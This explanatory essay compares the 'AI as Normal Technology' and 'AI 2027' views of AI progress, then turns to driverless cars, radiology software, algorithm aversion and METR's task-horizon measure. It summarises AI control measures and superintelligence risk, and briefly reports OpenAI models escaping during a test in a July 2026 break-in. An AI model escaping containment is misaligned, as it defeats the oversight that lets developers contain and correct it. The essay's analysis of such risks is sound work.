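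"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. The view of AI as an imperfect tool has the same three parts, but people who hold it usually base their prediction on faults in the models. Narayanan and Kapoor base theirs mainly on how slowly people, firms and laws change, so a better model would not refute it.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, including the changes to firms and laws needed to use them well. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Some individuals use the editor to make simple apps,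 and society may eventually adapt to software tailored to each person. A breakthrough in models speeds up invention, but the later stages still proceed at their own speeds.

Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. The analogy with AI is weak in one respect, because electricity could not help to redesign a factory, whereas a capable AI might help a firm to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and differs between organisations, so each has to learn by trial and error.

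They also think counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade, but automating court filings would change the profession far more, and filings are much harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have professionals try a product in realistic work. When they wrote, such trials had generally found modest benefits.

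Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, which are easier to check than a neural network. AI systems also get less practice where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because losing a game harms no one, whereas driverless cars took over two decades to gather experience safely.

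The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that the argument about control has persuaded fewer readers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely, but they distinguish ability from power, the means to change the world. They think people can keep a very able system from gaining dangerous power. A firm can give it only the access a task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Nobody has to approve every action, and doing so would waste most of the benefit of automation. They expect such supervision to become a growing share of human work, and they expect firms to pay for it because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

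"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that risks come mainly from deployment. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates this argument, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test, not while working for a customer. Better isolation, the kind of ordinary engineering the essay recommends, might have prevented the break-in. But developers need such controls before a product exists, which a policy focused on deployment could overlook.

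### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and colleagues focus on work inside the AI companies. Researchers improve a model by choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting the results, nearly all of it on computers. If AI can do this work, a company can develop its next model more quickly without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, tracks this process with a series of milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a *superhuman AI researcher* would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation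 of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

An invented example shows why the last steps could be so quick. Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the old pace of research. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speed then stays the same, superintelligence arrives in about 21 months. If the speed also doubles after each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the three years' worth of progress take about 7.1, 3.5 and 1.8 months, or roughly a year in all.

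Whether research can keep speeding up depends on the work that AI can't hurry. Let b be the share of research time that goes on such work, for example waiting for experiments to run or for data from the outside world. If AI makes everything else k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/k)

This factor cannot exceed 1/b. Research can become at most 20 times as fast if b is 5%, and at most twice as fast if b is 50%. The scenario depends on b being small. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

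### Resilience or a pause

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing now to limit the harm from unforeseeable events. Many of the measures they propose would help however AI develops. These include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, hiring technical experts into government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. To reduce phishing, for instance, they would rely more on email filters than on models that refuse to write persuasive messages, since a marketer's request can look the same as a criminal's. They also favour open models and several regulators instead of one.

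"AI as Normal Technology" implies gradual deployment under sector-specific rules, with governments also removing obstacles to adoption. For example, a US law from 2000 helped online commerce grow by giving electronic signatures legal force. The paper mostly opposes nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that such restrictions are hard to enforce and warns that if many services relied on a few models, one flaw could affect them all.

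*AI 2027* was a forecast without recommendations, but anyone who believes it has reason to restrict the most capable systems before the public can use them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human intentions, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

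Compromise between the two views is impossible on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models would help to govern normal AI but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence. Tight central control might contain a superintelligence, but it would needlessly concentrate power in a few hands if AI is normal. They refuse to choose between such policies by weighing probabilities, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating them.

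Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk that may turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks a low priority. The asteroid partly supports that objection, because a 2% chance was reason to measure urgently. There would also have been years to act if the measurements had confirmed an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, but if Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about the speed of change, the results could come too late.

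A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, points out that the argument against drastic safety laws does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. People can miss this distinction if they take "normal" to mean that governments should leave AI alone.

### Common ground

At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

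Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the result would not be at all normal. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world rather than emerge from a laboratory.

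The groups also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems. They wanted independent audits of AI developers, more expertise in government and wider use of AI in the economy. Both thought rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, so they wanted the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

Several of their shared expectations were specific enough to check. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly in September 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's October 2026 proofs contradicted that forecast more than two years early. Both sides also said they would not be very surprised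 if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so such a failure would not count much against either view.

### How the dates moved

Even when *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall later than the single most likely year, because the event could come decades after that year but only a few years before it. The milestones in the table differ, so some of the dates aren't directly comparable.

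| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2027 most likely; medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Thomas Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| February 2026 | Coding automation to superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029, if the pace of 2025 continued |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
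| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, according to every author of the update |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The February dates come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. Later data raised the estimated pace to about 75%. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had made Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder more than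 a year earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If uplift is u today, the gain is u − 1, and the method assumes that this gain doubles every d months. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

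Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The gain (the uplift minus 1) would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months, until May 2028. If the present uplift was 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it was only 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, the date becomes April 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

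Anthropic's employees may well exaggerate. But if they always report twice the true gain, for example, the exaggeration changes the estimate of present uplift, not the growth rate. The gain they reported rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, more than three doublings. The forecast depends on whether their exaggeration also grew during those months, perhaps because they were excited about new models.

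The scenario predicted technology better than it predicted society. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace overall, but public concern about AI, as measured by the survey the group had chosen, had risen much less than expected. China had not consolidated its AI projects, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what 2026 would look like, which was accurate about the technology but not about its social effects. The scenario's record supports their view that AI's effects are harder to predict than its abilities.

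### The report that moved the forecast to 2027

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though it would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their figure fits 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range.

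Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The surprise could mean that either the model or METR's estimate was wrong. In one of their new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But these simulations came from the extreme end of the model's range, and the model had just been far off for reasons the group could not identify with confidence. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

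METR's report was the biggest reason for the revision. It is better evidence than the reception of a product like GPT-5 because METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. But outsiders can't fully check it. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A commercial reason for secrecy is plausible, but both groups had wanted companies to publish this kind of information.

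The report also influenced people outside the group. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who in December 2025 had expected AGI within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. He argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence later usually think the main obstacle is the next step, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. He also suspects that some of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments rather than AI's own work.

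Lifland and colleagues had partly allowed for such obstacles in August. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make his dates "a bit" later, and Brendan Halstead made the final takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. These allowances are small for what Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the main constraint. The formula for research speed supports Tadepalli's caution, because a speed-up of 1.7 only rules out values of b above about 59% (1/1.7). If b were 50%, research could never go much faster than it does now, but if b were 5%, an explosive takeoff would still be possible.

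### Use, revenue and research in 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, which fits both accounts. That number shows that companies can deploy software quickly, but it does not measure how many hours people use AI or whether they have reorganised their work.

Revenue is more informative because it measures what customers pay for AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May after growing about tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This is faster than one would expect if organisations took decades to find uses for AI. But even if every customer were American, $47 billion would be less than 0.2% of the country's economic output of roughly $30 trillion, so AI could still be at an early stage of adoption. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold, Anthropic's revenue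 would approach $1.2 trillion by May 2028, or about 4% of American output, which is much more than one would expect from a technology that spreads over decades.

Anthropic's internal figures show how far AI has taken over AI development. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports from the company's share filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate, but the increase is too large to ignore. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20%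 of the published papers in a benchmark of research skills, and that fifteen months later they had reached the top of the benchmark's scale.

In response to the chart behind the 26% figure, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that neither amounts to faster progress or an intelligence explosion. The gap between 45 times as much code and twice the pace of progress supports him. Extra code helps only if it makes a better model, and somebody still has to decide what is worth building. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field advances more slowly. METR's estimate is evidence against such a slowdown at Anthropic, at least so far.

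Doubling the pace of progress is still a large change. Lifland and colleagues point out that it matters much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power, which more productive staff don't by themselves increase. Anthropic warns in its share filing, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

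Software companies offer the best test of what happens to jobs when AI does most of a task. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Narayanan reports that many teams have since reached that point but still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. His short post gives no measurements, but an explosion in output would have been hard to miss. Stable employment does not refute *AI 2027*, and it is weak evidence about how close strong AGI is, because both sides agreed in the joint statement that workers would probably move to other tasks until strong AGI arrived.

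Anthropic also accepts part of the case for gradual change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company thinks that even AI that designs its own successors could not learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades, or make elections come sooner. But many of the dangers that worry Kokotajlo and colleagues don't depend on such slow processes. Mythos could find ways into computer systems before most of the economy had changed. Society can be slow to benefit from AI and still face early danger from a few people using it, or from the AI itself.

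### What would change each side's mind

One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that it is hard to refute. They say that many readers find it almost tautological, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that history is the sensible starting point until there is specific evidence against it.

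They have named some evidence that would count against their thesis. In their newsletter they wrote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated this exception in July but still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, he had also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That is a good test because it concerns a product in ordinary use. The self-improvement condition is vaguer, since Anthropic's research is already partly automated and nobody has said how much automation would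 count.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* and its updates have the great advantage of being much easier to check. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare events with their scenario and have moved their dates both earlier and later. The risk is that they can always move a date again. Their latest forecast leaves less room for that, because the group considers a superhuman AI researcher likely by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If the companies don't slow down and still need their human researchers in January 2028, the group will have been wrong about the step it considered most predictable. If the companies no longer need them, the dispute will turn to whether an AI that excels at AI research can also learn medicine, law and management without years of practice in each.

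## Driverless cars and radiology software in use with known faults

Both sides of the dispute over AGI cite driverless cars and radiology software because these technologies have been in use for years despite known faults. In 2016, prominent people forecast that each would match or replace human workers within about five years. Both forecasts were wrong about the date. Driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week, but hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

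### From Ford's promise to Waymo's taxis

In an August 2016 press release, Ford announced that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 (Electrek, 2016). Other companies made similar promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such forecasts by executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the 18 forecasts for 2025 or earlier had come true.

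On 1 January 2018, Brooks himself predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in part of a major American city. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", though he added that it isn't what people were promised, because remote staff help the cars. Brooks, a careful sceptic, was still too pessimistic by eight years on his own count, while the executives had been too optimistic by years.

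Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, so they need no human supervision under certain conditions, such as staying inside a mapped area. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, and nobody has built one. Waymo got its service running without solving driving in general, by choosing places its software could handle and paying people to deal with what the software couldn't.

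The cars' need for human help is clearest when too little is available. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm this. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Stopped cars blocked busy intersections until Waymo suspended the service. Brooks also describes gig workers who earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

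Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in central San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. These mistakes led General Motors to suspend the service within weeks and close it for good in December 2024.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

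Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It puts the rates at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of fault. The company uses the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles.

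Waymo bases the human figure on police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense streets have more crashes. Finally, it raises the figure because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Without this last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

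In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. They used about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table shows their results alongside Waymo's.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference by Waymo's analysis | Difference by IIHS, all reportable crashes |
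|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| All cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin result in the last column is based on very few crashes. San Francisco matters more because it accounts for nearly 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. IIHS found a much smaller advantage there than Waymo did. The two columns measure different kinds of crash in different years, and the extra weight Waymo gives to dense streets may also explain some of the gap. But even if the human crash rate in San Francisco were only half what Waymo assumes, Waymo's cars would still have had about 76% fewer injury crashes overall. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The evidence that these cars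 injure fewer people on city streets is now strong.

The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the American average of somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a precise comparison. The benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, as IIHS explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Other companies don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

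### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that such incidents continued despite an earlier restriction and fixes that followed similar ones in May. The department called it an imminent hazard to public safety. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them but kept its cars running on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them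 for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone isn't counted in the crash statistics. A system can be much safer than people on average and still have a fault that few people have. Since every car runs much the same software, the fault is likely to recur until engineers fix it. California's officials banned the use in which this fault was dangerous and allowed the rest to continue, without having to decide whether such faults are inherent in the technology.

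### Hinton's advice and what happened to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two turned out differently.

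The prediction was partly right. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American regulators have since cleared over 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. According to Knowable Magazine, software now matches or exceeds physicians' performance, although this is truer of some tasks than others.

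Hinton's advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements. Estimates of average pay in 2025 range from $520,000 to $571,000. Mousa, who uses the lower figure, puts the increase since 2015 at 48%, or roughly 10% after inflation. Radiologists train for five or six years, so a medical student who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 could have qualified in 2021 or 2022, in time for the shortage.

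Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy" (quoted in The Decoder). At the Mayo Clinic, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

### Why the software did not replace them

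Most radiology models do one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. The models also lack context that a doctor has. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because both look bright.

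A radiology model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a different hospital uses it, because the scanners and patients differ and the training images tend to be clear ones that experts agreed on. Among models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Each new hospital would therefore need to check a model again before relying on it.

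Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Many of their contracts cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A few programs are allowed to work without a physician, including IDx-DR, which checks adults with diabetes for eye disease. It must reject blurred images, and its maker pays the damages if it makes a mistake while a clinic is following the instructions.

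Radiologists also do much more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and took up none of their time, each radiologist could handle at most 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as many cases. A 56% increase in demand would then keep them all employed. Such an increase is plausible, since the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when digital images replaced film and results came back faster. The 36% may be out of date, however. A reader of Mousa's article points out that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images.

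These causes support different forecasts. Better models could remove the first two, and general models that handle many kinds of scan may already be doing so. The rules on payment and liability could remain even if the software were perfect. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks the rules are now the main obstacle. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he says in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article that disputes his claim. If he is right, the number of radiologists is poor evidence of what the software can do, but still good evidence of how quickly a regulated profession changes. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about technology in general.

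### How people respond when a machine errs

After the IIHS study, the head of an association of state safety officials complained that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Psychologists have found the same double standard in experiments.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Some of the five experiments asked for predictions of how well business students would do, based on their application files, and the others asked for a ranking of American states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw how far off the model's forecasts were, while others saw the person's results, both or neither. They all then chose which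 forecasts would decide their bonus. The people's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's on the first task and 90% to 97% more on the second. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a remedy. Participants predicted school pupils' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, and learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, letting people move a forecast by just 2 points raised the share from 47% to about 70%, so they seem to have wanted some control, even if only a little.

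Later studies narrowed the finding. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) confirmed that after receiving bad advice, people reduce their reliance on a computer more than on a person. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Their participants had generally not watched the algorithm fail, so people seem to react to errors they can see rather than dislike algorithms in general.

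In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested whether warning people about an AI's errors makes them more willing to accept it. Their assistant looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only 50% of the time. Before using it, some people saw a dial showing its accuracy, some read examples of how it worked, and some received a slider that controlled how readily it flagged a message. This preparation made people more willing to accept the assistant. People also preferred a version that raised more false alarms to an equally accurate one that missed more meetings, probably because a false alarm is easy to see and dismiss.

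Calling a tool imperfect can therefore keep people using it, but it doesn't ensure that they use it well. In breast screening, for example, American regulators approved software in 1998 that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of mammograms. Trials had been promising, but in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for its use in 2018.

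Doctors knew that this software made mistakes, and a person always made the final decision. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without them found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance. This result is consistent with algorithm aversion, even though it looks like the opposite. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after each forecast, whereas a doctor gets no signal when the software overlooks a tumour. People may therefore trust a system with hidden errors more than a better one whose errors they can see.

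### What carries over to language models

In driving and radiology, the most harmful errors are rare, so a demonstration provides almost no evidence about them. A car with 100 times Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still have a 93% chance of driving 1,000 miles without one. Similarly, if an AI agent handles a company's payments or patient records well for a week, that is little evidence about the worst mistake it would make in a year. In these jobs too, adoption is likely to come long after AI is able to do the work, especially where the law requires a licensed person to sign off on it.

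The analogy is much weaker for ordinary office work. Hospitals needed a separate model for each question, each with its own training data, while a single language model can summarise a contract, write a program and describe a photograph, and improving it may improve all three. Most users also don't need a regulator's approval, and a chatbot's developer can give every customer a better version overnight. By contrast, a company that retrains a medical model has to get it cleared again, which keeps hospitals behind the best available technology, and Waymo needs cars, maps and permits for each new city.

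Many tasks also tolerate errors. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. The volume is enormous, and a wrongly deleted post usually does little harm. Much of what people ask of language models is closer to moderation than to reading a scan, because someone can discard a poor draft or test faulty code. Forecasts based on radiology will probably underestimate how quickly people will adopt AI for such work.

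Fast distribution spreads faults as well as improvements. During the San Francisco power outage, it was sensible for each car to request help, but hundreds of cars did so at the same time, and that caused the trouble. Millions of people now rely on the same few language models, so a mistake that one careful user would catch can appear in thousands of offices before anyone there knows it is common.

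## AI agents at work

A company that gives work to an AI agent has to decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results. People on both sides of the debate over what agents can do often start from METR's chart of the length of tasks agents can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that many people first encountered the case that AI matters through the benchmark behind the chart. The chart is based on tidy software tests. Agents score lower on tests closer to ordinary work, and neither kind of test is enough on its own for a company to decide whether to use an agent.

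### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

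The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks, skilled contractors attempt the work against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the others, it relies on estimates. Each agent then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

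P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the contractors start without knowing the project. So METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

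### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The same curve gives the longest task an agent can complete at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β)

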